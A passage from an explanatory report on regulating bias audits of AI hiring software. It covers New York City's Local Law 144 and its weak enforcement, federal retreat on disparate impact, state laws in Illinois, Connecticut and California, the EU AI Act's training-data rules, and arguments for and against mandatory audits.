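The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because most applicants have no way of knowing that an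 employer has broken this law. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells these audits, still expect more structured enforcement.

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he plans to emphasise enforcing existing laws. However, law firms that advise employers have an interest in predicting a crackdown, and much of the department's recent activity concerns pricing and subscriptions.

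The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which became law in January, requires a study of how hiring software and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. It did not change the audit requirement.

### Federal retreat and state laws

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audit results but leaves it to others to act on them. The EEOC would once have been an obvious agency to do so, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the 2026 moves against the four-fifths rule went further. A low published ratio is now less likely to start a federal investigation, although applicants can still sue and the city's Commission on Human Rights still handles discrimination complaints.

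The city also borrowed from federal rules. It wrote the 1978 guidelines' formula into its own rule, so changes to the guidelines wouldn't affect it. But for its list of racial groups, the rule refers to a form that employers file with the EEOC. If the EEOC abolished the form, the city would probably have to write its own list.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two laws that address hiring software without requiring an audit. One is in Illinois, where since January 2026 an employer's use of AI violates civil rights law if it has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. The law also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but in June the state postponed its detailed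 rules on these notices.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose what the software is for, which personal data it analyses and where the data comes from. An employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. But a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test even though testing doesn't guarantee them immunity.

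Illinois prohibits disparate impact, whereas New York City only requires employers to measure it. The two approaches could work well together, since applicants can rarely prove disparate impact without figures for every group.

### California's auditors and Europe's datasets

California has started by regulating the auditors themselves, enacting AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and the news site CIO Dive reports that it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. New York City has no list of approved auditors. It bars people from auditing software they helped to build or distribute, and from doing an audit if they have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But it doesn't license auditors, so it can't revoke the licence of one who invents random scores.

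Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, at the same time. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. These organizations must show that they have relevant expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. McNerney presents the law mainly as a response to safety risks, so it is unclear how much attention the organizations will give to biased hiring data.

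No California law required an independent audit of AI as of July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and the state's new voluntary scheme doesn't require one either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the scheme to eventually lead to more required audits. If so, California will have time to decide what a competent audit involves before anyone has to buy one. New York City required audits without first settling this, and employers and auditors worked out the standards themselves.

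The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with training data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity if they can't detect or correct bias without it.

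These duties closely match the checks the supermarket's team made on its old CVs. But developers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee that an outsider will see the dataset. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that called for yearly assessments of high-risk systems, including hiring software, but its legislature postponed the law in 2025.

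### Should the law require audits?

The best argument for requiring audits by law is that voluntary audits come mostly from companies that expect to do well. The company pymetrics got bad publicity for sharing its data, and a requirement that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. Despite its faults, Local Law 144 also made 116 audits public. They report results for combinations of race and sex, and most state how many people have missing information. Gerchick and colleagues could show how unreliable the ratios were only because employers had to publish the number of people with missing information.

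Critics reply that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives a company something to advertise. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave passes even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed anyone.

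Employers can easily avoid the law's requirements, so the burden falls mainly on conscientious ones. An employer that publishes honest results pays for the audit and risks a lawsuit, while a competitor that declares itself exempt avoids both. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Most of these complaints concern the law's design, and several could be fixed at little expense. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, permanent copies of old reports and a wider range of protected groups. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and to explain any exemption it claims. This would help more than a better formula because inspectors would know which employers to visit and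 could check their explanations.

Access to training data is harder to arrange because the vendors who hold it may be outside the city's jurisdiction. The city could forbid employers to use software whose vendor refuses to let an auditor examine the labels and make-up of the training set. A confidentiality agreement could address vendors' likely objection that this exposes trade secrets. The pymetrics auditors worked under one and still published their findings. Small employers might find such audits too expensive, so it would make sense for the vendor to pay for one examination of the training data and for each employer to check the results on its own applicants.
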